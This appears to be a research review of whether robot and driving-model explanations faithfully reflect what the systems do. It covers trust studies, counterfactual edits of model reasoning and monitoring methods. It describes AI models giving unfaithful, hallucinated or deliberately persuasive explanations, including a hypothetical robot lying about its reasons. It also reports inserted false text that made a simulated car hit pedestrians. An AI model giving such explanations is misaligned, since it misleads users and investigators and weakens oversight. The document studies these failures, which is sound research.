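Both kinds of explanation helped people considerably. The robot's other sensors still worked, so when the camera missed a gunman, the microphone could pick up an unfriendly conversation. This disagreement between the sensors also lowered the robot's confidence. So people could learn to put on their gear when the sensors disagreed or the confidence was low. The explanations were true because the software produced them from the robot's own readings and beliefs. If the robot had always reported that its camera and microphone agreed, people would have lost the warning that the disagreement gave them.

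When the faulty robot explained itself, people trusted it almost as much as the perfect one, whose trust ratings were between 6.2 and 6.6. Wang and colleagues suggest that a faulty robot that explains itself may deserve more trust than a silent one because it is more useful. That is reasonable, but a manager couldn't have told from the trust ratings alone which robot had the broken camera.

People who saw only a confidence figure also felt that they understood how the robot made its decisions, though the figure doesn't explain them. Wang and colleagues call this concerning. They point out that the figure helped people decide when to trust the robot about as well as the sensor readings did, which can be enough for an operator, but that it would not help an engineer trace the errors to the camera.

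The explanation that people trust most may also leave out something the robot depends on. Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, built a robot that learned to open medicine bottles from 64 human demonstrations. Its planner learned the usual order of actions, such as pushing, twisting and pulling, and its touch model predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper. The robot made 31 attempts at each of five bottles. It succeeded significantly more often with both components than with either alone, and the two performed about equally well on their own. On the hardest cap, which the robot had to pinch at specific points, the touch model did better than the planner.

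The researchers then divided 150 people into five groups, which watched the robot succeed once and fail once at opening a bottle. Four of the groups also saw an explanation. Everybody rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. They then watched a new attempt without explanations and predicted each next action from eight options. Edmonds and colleagues report these averages:

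| Explanation shown | Trust (0–100) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48% |
| Live display of the plan | 81.9 | 64% |
| Live display of the forces | 75.7 | 54% |
| Both displays | 82.6 | 64% |
| Text summary at the end | 70.1 | 59% |

The plan display raised trust by about 10 points. The force display raised it by 4, which was not statistically significant. A developer who chose explanations by trust would probably show the plan and leave out the forces, although the touch model mattered most for the hardest cap. If the robot then failed because it misjudged the forces while pinching the cap, the display would still show a sensible plan.

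People who read the text summary predicted the robot's actions significantly better than people who saw no explanation, but they trusted the robot no more. Prediction is a better measure of understanding than trust because each prediction is right or wrong, though Jacovi and Goldberg's objection about user performance still applies.

Neither experiment included false explanations, but *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) did. It showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car in nine situations. Each person saw three versions of every situation, which differed only in the explanation. When the car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." One wrong version called the pedestrian a cyclist, and the other also said that the car was merging right.

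| Average answer | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

People clearly penalised wrong explanations, and even rated the driving as worse when it hadn't changed. But anyone could see these errors in the video, so the ratings are weak evidence that plausibility is a fair guide to correctness. The researchers wrote the explanations to fit each scene, so people gave their highest ratings to sentences that matched the road and the manoeuvre, even though nobody had traced those sentences to the driving software. If the car had braked for a shadow just as a pedestrian stepped out, "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" would have looked equally accurate.

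People often miss less obvious errors. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended not to notice wrong explanations and believed the system anyway. They also cite an experiment by Koo and colleagues in which drivers preferred to hear only why a car was acting but drove more safely when they also heard what it was doing. Giving these drivers the explanations they preferred would have made their driving somewhat less safe.

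### Stated confidence and persuasive text

An AI's stated confidence affects whether people accept its advice, but it doesn't always improve their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews several experiments on AI advice. In one, people accepted recommendations more often when the displayed confidence was high, but their decisions were no better overall because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In another, hedged wording made people accept less advice without making them more accurate, so it reduced their reliance on both good and bad answers.

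Rechkemmer and Yin, also cited in the review, found that the accuracy people observed affected their acceptance more than the stated confidence did. This is reassuring for an operator who watches a robot place hundreds of bottles a day, but less so for rare failures, and it doesn't help someone who encounters the robot only once.

*Uncertainty on Display* (2025) tested self-driving vehicles that showed their confidence to pedestrians, and found that the display raised trust and perceived safety, particularly when the confidence was high. An earlier study by Cumbal and colleagues, in a lower-stakes setting, found little effect except that people considered the robot more predictable. A pedestrian who sees 95% on a car usually has no record of the car's past accuracy to compare it with, so the display can be no more trustworthy than the car's calibration. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*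 (2026) proposes testing whether people would better judge how much to trust an AI agent from reliability figures measured from its behaviour than from its own statements of confidence.

Many robots now use language models to write their explanations, which can be convincing even when the robot's decision is wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two 2026 studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people were often persuaded by a model's explanations of its own incorrect answers. According to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), earlier research shows that explanations can increase people's reliance on language models. The same paper also describes a study in which people looking up information noticed the consistency of a model's answers more than their correctness. A robot could therefore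 seem reliable because it always gives the same neat reason.

Developers can also deliberately make such explanations more persuasive. For a large behavioural experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) instructed a language model to explain its predictions in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive terms. An analysis confirmed that the texts differed in persuasiveness, and the extremely persuasive ones contained exaggerated and manipulative language. A company could make a robot's explanations more persuasive in the same way without changing how the robot makes decisions.

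*Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the same danger for robots that explain themselves through a language model. The model may invent facts or fail to reflect the robot's internal reasoning, and its explanation can still be convincing. The paper argues that developers should aim for "justified trust", which matches what the robot can do, instead of trying to make people trust the robot more.

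### Is a simplified or untrue explanation ever good enough?

Sakai and Nagai point out that people, too, often describe a thought process different from the one they used, and ask whether robots should be allowed to do the same. In their mildest example, which seems to harm nobody, a robot solves a difficult mathematics problem with a complex formula, then explains the solution with a figure that the user can follow. They also argue that a complete explanation of everything a robot does would be far more than a listener could take in.

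True explanations can also be useless. In *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (2021), Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues describe a person who puts a shirt in the washing machine and asks a robot to wash it. The robot takes the shirt out and, when asked why, replies, "Because the shirt was in the washing machine." The person wanted the robot's reason for removing it, which was that soaking the shirt in warm water first would help remove the dirt.

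Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues define a good explanation as the smallest set of steps, E, that lets the listener see how the robot will reach its goal:

minimise |E|, subject to P(listener sees how the goal is reached | E) > α

Here |E| is the number of steps and α is the level of understanding the listener needs. Measuring this probability directly is very difficult, so the software looks for steps that are hard to avoid on the way to the goal and presents those the listener seems not to know about.

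Like this kind of simplification, contrastive explanations leave things out without saying anything false. In one of Winikoff's examples, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation lists six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out. The answer to "Why did you get your own card instead of someone else's?" needs only two: the agent's own card was available, and the agent prefers using it. In simulations with 1,000 randomly generated plans, the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full one had more than ten items. Winikoff also cites an experiment by Omeiza and colleagues in which people who received contrastive explanations were better at assigning responsibility for a collision or near miss, so a shorter explanation may help investigators too.

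In the mathematics example, "This figure shows why the answer is right" is true, but "I used this figure to find the answer" is false. A robot arm could make the same distinction. If it says "The direct route is safe because nothing is in the way," it is justifying a movement, and an operator can check that justification regardless of what actually steered the arm. "I took the direct route because nothing was in the way" is a claim about what caused the movement, which an engineer or investigator may rely on. A robot that can't faithfully report the causes of its actions could still offer justifications, as long as it labels them as such.

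No such rewording fixes the explanation about the dirty cup. Sakai and Nagai consider an even worse version, in which the robot says it bought the new cup "because today is your birthday". They expect that most people would be furious to discover the lie, and that explanations from a robot that only told lies would be meaningless. They leave open how much untruth people would tolerate in a working relationship.

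People rationalise, but that is a weak argument for letting robots do it when the stakes are high. Accident investigators don't simply accept what people say about their own actions. A false explanation built into a robot's software could also mislead the users of every machine running that software, whereas one person's rationalisation usually concerns a single event.

A true explanation can mislead as badly as a false one if it leaves something out. Suppose the household robot explains that it bought a cup "because there was one too few in the cupboard". That is true, but it omits that the robot broke the missing cup, so the engineer still has no reason to inspect the gripper. A better test of an explanation is whether it omits a fact that would change what the listener does. The engineer needs to know how the cup broke, but someone laying the table doesn't.

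Software that shortens explanations can get this wrong. In one of Winikoff's pancake situations, the short explanation covered why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip. People preferred the full explanation, and Winikoff suggests that they may not have been wondering about tossing. The smallest-set method has a similar weakness because it selects steps that matter for reaching the goal, so it would include soaking the shirt but might omit a warning that the water is scalding.

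Mazzola and colleagues recommend simple explanations for everyday users and more detailed ones for developers. This works if the software bases both on the same record of what drove the action, rather than writing a separate, convenient story for each audience. An engineer or investigator can then recover what the user's version left out.

Even the detailed version will not be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation loses some information because it approximates the model's reasoning, and that for some inputs the two will differ. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose measuring how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. A car's explanation that it braked for a pedestrian might be reliable in daylight but not at dusk. A graded standard allows explanations to simplify the robot's reasoning, but the dirty-cup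 explanation would still fail because dirt played no part in the robot's decision.

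## Do the reasons that robot models state cause what they do?

In some driving models, the stated reasons partly influence how the car drives, while in others their meaning has almost no effect. Comparing a model's text with its driving can't show whether the reasons have an effect, because both may come directly from the image. To find out, researchers have to change something, such as the text, and see whether the driving changes too.

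### Two tests and their controls

The more direct test is to edit the stated reasoning. Researchers give the model a scene, let it write its reasoning, and replace that text before the model plans its path. They keep the images, the car's speed and any random numbers the same. If they change "keep lane" to "stop for the pedestrian" and the planned path stays the same, the stated reasoning wasn't causing the model's choice of path.

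In the other test, researchers erase an object that the model gave as its reason, such as a parked truck, from the camera images and have the model state its reason and plan its path again. If the new text still mentions the truck, it isn't based on the image. If the text no longer mentions the truck but the path still swerves around the empty space, the truck probably didn't cause the swerve. If both change, the stated reason may be the true one, but the edit could also have affected the text and the path separately.

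Editing a model's text can disturb the model for reasons unrelated to meaning, so researchers need controls. In VLADriveBench, a study of three driving models, Nguyen and colleagues first put each model's own text back through the editing procedure unchanged. The planned paths shifted by less than 2 millimetres, so any larger shift after an edit must come from the new words.

It could still come from the wording and not the meaning, because a network's output can change whenever its input does. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase of the same text:

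effect of meaning = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

D is the average distance between matching points on two planned paths. If negating a sentence moves the path by 0.7 metres and paraphrasing it moves the path by 0.5 metres, only the 0.2-metre difference counts as an effect of meaning.

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 171 papers, sets two further conditions for a useful test. The edit must leave the model with a plausible input, because a network can do almost anything when given nonsense. Researchers should also expect the edit to change behavior only at the text's level of detail. For example, "Yield to the pedestrian" should affect whether the car yields, but it doesn't specify every point on the car's path.

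### Text that agrees with the driving without steering it

ORION is a driving model that writes a short scene description, a short list of important objects and a short driving decision before it moves. Nguyen and colleagues tested it in CARLA, the driving simulator that also produced its training data, in scenes with one critical feature, such as a pedestrian or a stop sign. They checked whether the intention in the text (to speed up, hold speed or slow down) matched the speed that the model commanded. The two matched along 74% to 100% of the road, depending on the scene and the distance to that feature.

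The text was much less reliable about the surroundings. When a pedestrian was standing or walking in the lane, between 50% and 72% of ORION's texts mentioned things that weren't there, not counting one nonexistent car that appeared constantly. The researchers checked 126 texts by hand and found that 14% contradicted themselves.

The researchers then edited the text while ORION drove along an empty city street. The car drove faster when the edited text warned of a pedestrian, an animal or a red light, although these warnings should have slowed it. It averaged more than 8 metres per second, compared with 6.45 when it used its own text.

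Next, they took a text that ORION had written at a moment when it braked, and inserted it at every step of a run. The text described a clear road and recommended maintaining speed. With it inserted, the planned route for the next three seconds became shorter in 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect (81.4% of steps, 0.43 metres). Replacing the whole text with the word "depicts", repeated over and over, had nearly twice the effect.

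ORION's text therefore influences its driving, but in ways that have little to do with what the text means. The opening scene description, often as bland as "clear weather", affected the driving more than the text about objects or the decision, and long strings of the repeated word "depicts" generally slowed the car more than short ones. If the researchers had only deleted the text, they would have seen the driving change and might have concluded that the stated reasons determined it.

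### Text that does steer the car

NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 writes a single sentence, and a separate part of the network then plans a path from the images and that sentence. It did worse than ORION in the agreement test. Its text and driving agreed along 47% of the last ten metres before a crossing pedestrian, and along 13% of the stretch 10 to 20 metres before a stopped car in its lane. Much of the disagreement arose because the car slowed down early and was already crawling while the text still called for slowing down, which the scoring counted as a mismatch.

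When Nguyen and colleagues edited the car's text on the empty city street, the car responded to the meaning of the edited text. The table shows the change in planned distance over the next two seconds, averaged over seven runs.

| Inserted text | Change in planned distance |
|---|---|
| The model's own text | 0 m |
| Stop for a pedestrian in the lane | −0.35 m |
| Stop for a stationary car in the lane | −0.39 m |
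| Accelerate, the road is clear | +0.08 m |

These differences are small at each step but add up. When the researchers kept inserting the sentence about a stationary car, after 5.9 seconds the car had travelled 20 metres less than normal. On a suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four of its normal trials because its text kept mentioning speed bumps and animals that didn't exist. When the researchers replaced its text with the sentence about a clear road, it reached the end every time.

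The same influence can be dangerous. The researchers put an obstacle on the simulated road and kept telling the model that the road was clear and that it should accelerate. The car always stopped when the model used its own text, but with the false text it hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false text had no effect. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an obstacle has to be conspicuous enough in the image to override the text. That is a reasonable guess from four trials in each of three situations, but the model may simply treat cars and people differently.

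### What faithful reasoning can cost

These trials show a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. The text can explain what the car does only if it affects the driving, but then a mistake in the text can cause a mistake in the driving.

Alpamayo 1.5 also produced false text when researchers hadn't inserted any. With a pedestrian in the lane, 17% to 19% of its texts mentioned things that weren't there, and 14% to 24% failed to mention the pedestrian. Nguyen and colleagues expect the model to do better on real roads, because it was trained on real driving and CARLA's images were unlike its training data.

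The description of ORION as the robust side of the trade-off seems generous, because a warning about a pedestrian made ORION drive about a quarter faster. Its text affected its driving in a way that nobody could predict from reading the text. A model that ignored its text completely would be a better example of robustness.

As one remedy, they suggest limiting how much the text can influence safety-critical decisions. For instance, a car could brake for a visible person whatever its text contains. The text would then no longer faithfully explain the braking, but the car could report the override separately as "emergency braking, obstacle detected". This trade-off is a problem mainly for systems whose only explanation is the model's own text.

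Tying text to movement may also reduce a model's general understanding. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about recorded street scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 37% correctly, while Cosmos-Reason-2, the general-purpose model it is built on, answered 71% correctly.

Chembu and colleagues suspect that Alpamayo's score fell because of a reward its developers used in reinforcement learning, a training stage that scores a model's own outputs and reinforces the better ones. The reward favoured text that matched the planned path. OpenREAD, another driving model, had a reward that graded its answers separately from its driving, and it scored only 2 points below the model it came from. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of three models that differ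 in many other ways. Part of Alpamayo's loss may also come from a failure to follow instructions, because its score was below the 46% expected from guessing and the benchmark counts answers in the wrong format as wrong.

### How far can edited text move the car?

Manalu and colleagues ran similar tests on recordings of real driving, using 799 scenes from the DriveLM collection and 349 driving events from PhysicalAI-AV. They tested ORION, Alpamayo R1, its successor Alpamayo 1.5, and AutoVLA, which writes its reasoning and then plans its path as a series of movement tokens.

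They edited each model's text in five ways:

- deleting it;
- replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length;
- inserting the decision sentence from another scene;
- negating the decision with a fixed template;
- having a language model rewrite the decision, for example from nudging right to nudging left.

To judge whether the effects were large, they also blanked out the model's cameras and measured how far the path moved. The table shows each edit's effect minus the effect of a paraphrase, as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras.

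| Model and scenes | Deleted | Filler | Other scene | Negated | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 1% | 10% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% | −1% |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 15% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 18% | 19% |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to the removal of their text than to a change in its meaning. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. This result, obtained with different edits and real images, supports the one from the simulator. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded clearly to all three changes of meaning, and its largest response was 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

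Manalu and colleagues take that figure as a sign of weak coupling between reasoning and action. But the figure is hard to interpret because blanking the cameras is such a drastic change, which moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by more than 9 metres on average. Rewriting the decision moved it about 2 metres more than a paraphrase did. A car that followed the new text exactly might not need to move much further, since nudging left instead of right inside a lane takes only a metre or two. A better comparison would be with how far the path should have moved if the model had followed the new text.

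The zero in the table's last row may matter more than the 19%. Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text changed its path no more than a paraphrase did, whereas text with a different decision changed it considerably. In ordinary scenes, the model seems to produce much the same path from the images with or without its reasoning, and the text seems to make a difference mainly when it conflicts with the images. If so, an operator would benefit little from the reasoning when it is right but could still be harmed when it is wrong.

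The object-removal test used only PhysicalAI-AV and left out ORION. Manalu and colleagues looked for scenes where a model's text named one removable object as the reason for its action. They erased the object from every frame and camera view with an image-editing model that also removes shadows and reflections. People checked the results and rejected scenes where traces of the object remained, such as the glow of a removed car's tail light. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

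None of the new texts treated the erased object as still being there. This is good evidence that these models' reasons depend on what the cameras show, at least for the objects they name. But the paths didn't always follow the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the truck was erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed roughly the same. The researchers give examples of such mismatches but don't report how often they occur.

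### Left and right

Manalu and colleagues also checked the models' unedited outputs. For every scene in which the text stated that the car would move left or right, they looked at which side the planned path ended on.

| Model and scenes | Path ended on the stated side | Typical gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | not given |
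| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

The typical gap is the difference between the median endpoints of the two groups. At face value, Alpamayo 1.5's text predicts the model's direction no better than chance. This is surprising because Alpamayo 1.5 was the only model that responded consistently to changes in meaning.

Bends in the road could explain part of this. A car that simply keeps to its lane on a bend ends up to one side of where it was heading. After a distance d on a bend of radius R, it has moved sideways by roughly

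d² / 2R

A car following a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres moves about 2.5 metres sideways over 50 metres of driving. If the road bends left and the car nudges one metre to the right, as stated, its path still ends 1.5 metres to the left and counts as a contradiction. Foutter and colleagues instructed an AI model that labelled driving manoeuvres not to treat a sideways offset alone as evidence of a manoeuvre on a curving road. Manalu and colleagues describe no correction for this effect.

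Bends can hide a nudge of half a metre to either side, even though left and right bends should roughly cancel out over many scenes. If bends spread the endpoints by around 5 metres, and the groups of paths labelled "left" and "right" have some 75 scenes each, the gap between the groups' medians is uncertain by about a metre, which is about as large as the gap the nudges would create.

AutoVLA's high score may be misleading for a different reason. A gap of 7 metres suggests real turns, which stand out even on a bend. But AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction. If that instruction is to turn left, the text and the path can both follow it without the text affecting the path. This would fit AutoVLA's weak response to rewritten decisions. As with ORION, agreement between the text and the path would then be poor evidence that the text influences the path.

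Bends in the road can't explain the scene with the erased truck, where the road was the same both times but Alpamayo 1.5's path barely moved when its text changed from right to left. A fairer test would give the model a "left" and a "right" text in the same scene and measure which way the path shifts. The rewritten decisions already provide suitable pairs, but Manalu and colleagues measured only how far apart the paths moved, not in which direction.

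### Why do the studies disagree about Alpamayo?

Chembu and colleagues obtained a third result for Alpamayo 1.5, finding that inserted text had almost no effect on its planned path. In a recorded scene of a car accelerating through a green light, they inserted five texts calling for caution, an emergency stop, hard acceleration, a left turn or a right turn. Alpamayo 1.5 planned nearly the same path each time, even when the researchers hid both the camera images and the car's past movements. OpenREAD's paths were also nearly the same when it had the images, but began to vary with the text when the images were hidden.

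This result deserves less weight than the other two because it comes from a single scene. It is also odd that the text had no influence even when the model had almost no other input. Perhaps the inserted text never reached the part of the network that plans the path. To rule this out, researchers need a case where the text is known to have an effect, and Chembu and colleagues don't describe one. They did find that removing the text barely changed Alpamayo 1.5's path when the images and past movements were available, which agrees with the zero that Manalu and colleagues measured.

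There are at least two likely reasons for the remaining difference between the strong effect in VLADriveBench and the modest one on real recordings. One is the simulator. Alpamayo 1.5 learned from real roads, so CARLA's artificial images probably gave it a weaker signal, which let the text influence it more. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their effect sizes as upper limits and expect that on real images even less conspicuous obstacles would override a false text.

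The two groups also judged the size of the shifts differently. Nguyen and colleagues compared each shift with the ordinary variation in the model's paths, and by that standard a change of 0.35 metres is large. The average shift for a rewritten decision in Manalu and colleagues' study was 0.64 metres, which is small compared with the effect of blank cameras, the standard they used. The raw figures cover different stretches of the path and can't be compared directly, but they don't obviously conflict. Much of the disagreement is about what to call a strong effect.

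### Did reinforcement learning make the difference?

In both studies, Alpamayo 1.5 generally responded more to its text than Alpamayo R1 did. In the simulator, a sentence about a pedestrian shortened R1's planned distance by 0.04 metres, compared with 0.35 metres for Alpamayo 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which only the newer Alpamayo 1.5 underwent.

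NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1*, the notes that accompany the model's code, states that the released version did not go through the reinforcement-learning stage of the R1 method, which rewards agreement between text and movement. *Alpamayo R1 10B* (2025), NVIDIA's model card, explains that Alpamayo R1 was renamed Alpamayo 1. Nguyen and colleagues and Manalu and colleagues both tested the released version, so they were right to treat it as a model without reinforcement learning.

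Reinforcement learning may not have caused the difference. Manalu and colleagues write that the two models differ only in this last stage of training, but according to Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger vision-language model at its core and learned from more data. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5* (2026), the newer model's card, confirms the reinforcement learning and identifies the core model as Cosmos-Reason2. Any of these changes could have made the text more influential. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would require comparing two versions of one model, trained with and without that stage. NVIDIA has since released a larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, which none of these studies tested.

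### Do better reasons come with better driving?

If a model's stated reasoning determines how it drives, better reasoning should usually lead to better driving. Foutter and colleagues tested this on 200 real driving scenes, using versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' stated reasons differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's planned path was closer to the one a human driver had taken.

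The later version's sideways motion improved most reliably in scenes where its text had also improved. But it often improved where both texts were wrong about the scene, and even where the earlier version's text was better. For speed and distance along the road, the later version gained about as much with ungrounded text as with grounded text when the two versions' texts were similar. Foutter and colleagues call the link between text and driving inconclusive, which is fair because they divided 200 scenes among six categories, an average of about 33 each. Their result is a reason to doubt that better reasoning caused the better driving, and it partly motivated them to train a model on the consistency of its text.

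They also used an image-editing model to add hazards, such as fires, falling cyclists and cars on the wrong side of the road, to 66 real scenes, and another AI model judged the responses. Alpamayo 1.5's text responded suitably to the hazard in 17% of cases and its path did so in 15%, but both responded in matching ways in under 5%. In one scene it wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then planned to steer without slowing down. The low scores may partly reflect the artificial images, which none of the models had seen in training.

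Manalu and colleagues describe an earlier study that led to a more radical hypothesis. In 2025, Song and colleagues trained their own driving models with different kinds of information left out. The models still planned well without written reasoning, and even without camera images, but planned worse without the written background information that normally accompanied the images. Song and colleagues proposed the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which holds that the reasoning is a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator" of the plan.

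The hypothesis fits ORION and AutoVLA fairly well, and Alpamayo 1.5 poorly. The experiment behind it also shows only that a model can learn to plan without reasoning; a model trained with reasoning may still rely on it. Good planning without cameras is also a reason to doubt the test. In most recorded driving, the car keeps roughly the same speed and direction, so a model can probably score well by predicting that it will continue that way, and reasoning can do little to improve the score.

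Chembu and colleagues also found almost no correlation (about −0.1) across 13 models between how well a model answered questions about causes and how well it planned paths. This compares models with each other, so a particular model's text could still influence its own driving. They also described a hypothetical change to the scene in writing, such as the light being red instead of green, and asked the models for a new path. ORION's path stayed the same in 98.7% of cases. WiseAD, another driving model, did best and adapted suitably in 49%. But the cameras still showed the original scene, and on a real road it would be sensible for a car to follow the light its cameras show rather than a sentence that contradicts it.

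### Robots other than cars

These results may not hold for a robot arm. An arm usually has more time than a car, and its stated plan may list several steps, such as grasping a bottle and then turning to the rack. This could make the text either more useful or easier to ignore.

The evidence closest to household robots is indirect. In *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness...*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on answering questions about short videos, navigating buildings, and doing simulated household jobs. They used object detectors and similar software to check each claim in the models' step-by-step reasoning against the images. In the household jobs, the software confirmed only 64% of the claims from even the best model, GPT-4o. The share of confirmed claims fell by 18 points when the researchers altered the images but by only 3 points when they reworded the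 task, so the reasoning depended to some extent on the images.

Models with better-grounded reasoning also kept more of their performance in unfamiliar settings, with a correlation of 0.83. That makes grounding worth measuring, but it doesn't show that the reasoning guided the actions. Rahman and colleagues didn't replace the reasoning text to see whether the actions changed, and Tang and colleagues point out that even perfectly grounded text can have no effect on a planner's output. The models are also a few generations old, and none of them controlled a robot arm.

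The bottle-opening robot of Edmonds and colleagues provides more direct evidence from a physical arm, although it dates from 2019. The robot succeeded less often without its planner, so the plan it displayed did contribute to its actions. But that plan was part of the control software, and a sentence written by a VLA may not help control the robot.

Researchers could run both tests on the bottle robot. They could replace "the path is clear" with "a bottle is blocking the direct route" and see whether the arm goes around. They would have to repeat each version several times, because many robot models plan a slightly different movement on every run. The object test would be easier than it is for a car, because researchers wouldn't need to edit images. If the arm takes a detour and the model gives a second bottle as the reason, they could remove that bottle and run the robot again.

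## How can a robot be made to explain itself correctly, and can wrong explanations be caught?

Robots that decide by explicit goals or rules give the most dependable explanations, because software can read the reasons from the record of the decision. For small neural networks, researchers can also prove which inputs were enough to determine the output. Neither approach yet works inside a large VLA, so developers train such models to write text that matches their movements. A monitor can then compare the text with the planned movement while the robot operates. It catches many mismatches, but raises many false alarms and misses errors that appear in both the text and the movement.

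### Explanations from goals, causes and logs

Winikoff's software takes its explanations from a goal-plan tree, which sets out the ways a robot can reach a goal. At some points in the tree the robot must do everything listed, and at others it chooses one branch. Suppose the bottle robot uses this tree:

- Put the bottle away (choose one):
  - use the rack, if it has a free place (do in order):
    - grasp the bottle, if it is within reach;
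    - go to the rack (choose one): the direct route, if clear, or the detour, if clear;
    - release the bottle;
  - use the fridge, if its door is open.

The fridge is shut, both routes are clear, and the robot takes the direct one. If someone asks why it took that route, the method collects the goals above that action, the beliefs that made it possible or ruled out other branches, and the preferences implied by the robot's remaining choices. This gives six reasons: the robot wanted to put the bottle on the rack, the bottle was within reach, the rack had a free place, the fridge was shut, the direct route was clear, and the robot prefers the direct route to the detour.

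The question "Why did you take the direct route instead of the detour?" has a shorter answer: "The direct route was clear, and I prefer it to the detour." The method leaves out the goal, the free place and the fridge because both routes serve the same goal and lead to the same rack. It also leaves out the conditions for earlier actions, assuming that someone who asks about the route had no objection to the grasp.

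The robot checked that the direct route was clear before taking it, so that part of the answer is faithful. The software infers the preference from the fact that the robot took the direct route when the detour was also clear, so the answer would mention a preference even if the robot had picked a route at random. The answer can also be wrong because the robot's beliefs are wrong. If the camera missed a second glass bottle, the software has recorded "direct route clear" as true and will repeat it. An engineer who knows about the second bottle can at least see which belief was wrong.

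Other ways of representing a robot's decisions let it answer different questions. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) sorts them by a ladder of three abilities: noticing patterns, predicting the effects of an action, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. Behaviour trees, which arrange checks and actions in branches, are on the middle rung, along with Bayesian networks, which link events by probabilities. A robot with either can explain what it is doing and why. Answering "What if the route had been blocked?" requires the top rung, because the robot has to replay the situation with one fact changed. Marfil and colleagues also put "Why did I do this instead of that?" on the top rung, but Winikoff treats it as a question about a choice the robot really made, and in the bottle example the record of that choice was enough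 to answer it.

In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) tested a robot's explanations against known causes. The robot, a wheeled home assistant called TIAGo, ran errands in a studio flat. They gave each of its five software modules its own suitable explainer. For example, the navigation explainer used a language model to read the navigation logs, while the explainer for asking people for help used a causal model to find what change would have led to success. A selector passed each question to the explainer for the module that had failed. If nothing had failed, a language model chose the explainer.

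The researchers created 20 situations, for instance by placing obstacles or shortening a time limit, so they knew the true cause of each one. Varying the task and the wording of the question gave 180 explanations per method.

| Method | Gave the true cause | Included false facts | Fully accurate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector picks one explainer | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |
| All five explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |
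| One language model reads everything | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |

Irrelevant information evidently introduced errors. When the robot couldn't deliver a coffee because it was plugged into its charger, the merged explanation gave that cause but also included the false claim that the plan had left out the kitchen.

The 93% figure probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers built the explainers for modules whose likely faults they knew, and gave the navigation explainer an exhaustive list of examples. An unanticipated fault would be harder to explain. Three of the researchers also judged the answers, though they didn't know which method had produced each one. Even so, the test is much better than asking listeners whether they are satisfied.

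Logs help less with a vision-language-action model (VLA), because they can show that the gripper lost power but not why the network moved the arm left.

### Proving which inputs were enough

A formal explanation of a neural network's output is a set of inputs that provably suffices to fix that output. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, split the features of an input x, such as its pixels, into the explanation A and the remaining features B. A is a valid explanation if

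|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ

for every altered input x′ that keeps the features in A unchanged and moves each feature in B by at most ε. Here f is the network's output, and δ is the largest change in output that counts as no change, which is zero for a label. A is also minimal if freeing any one of its features could change the output by more than δ.

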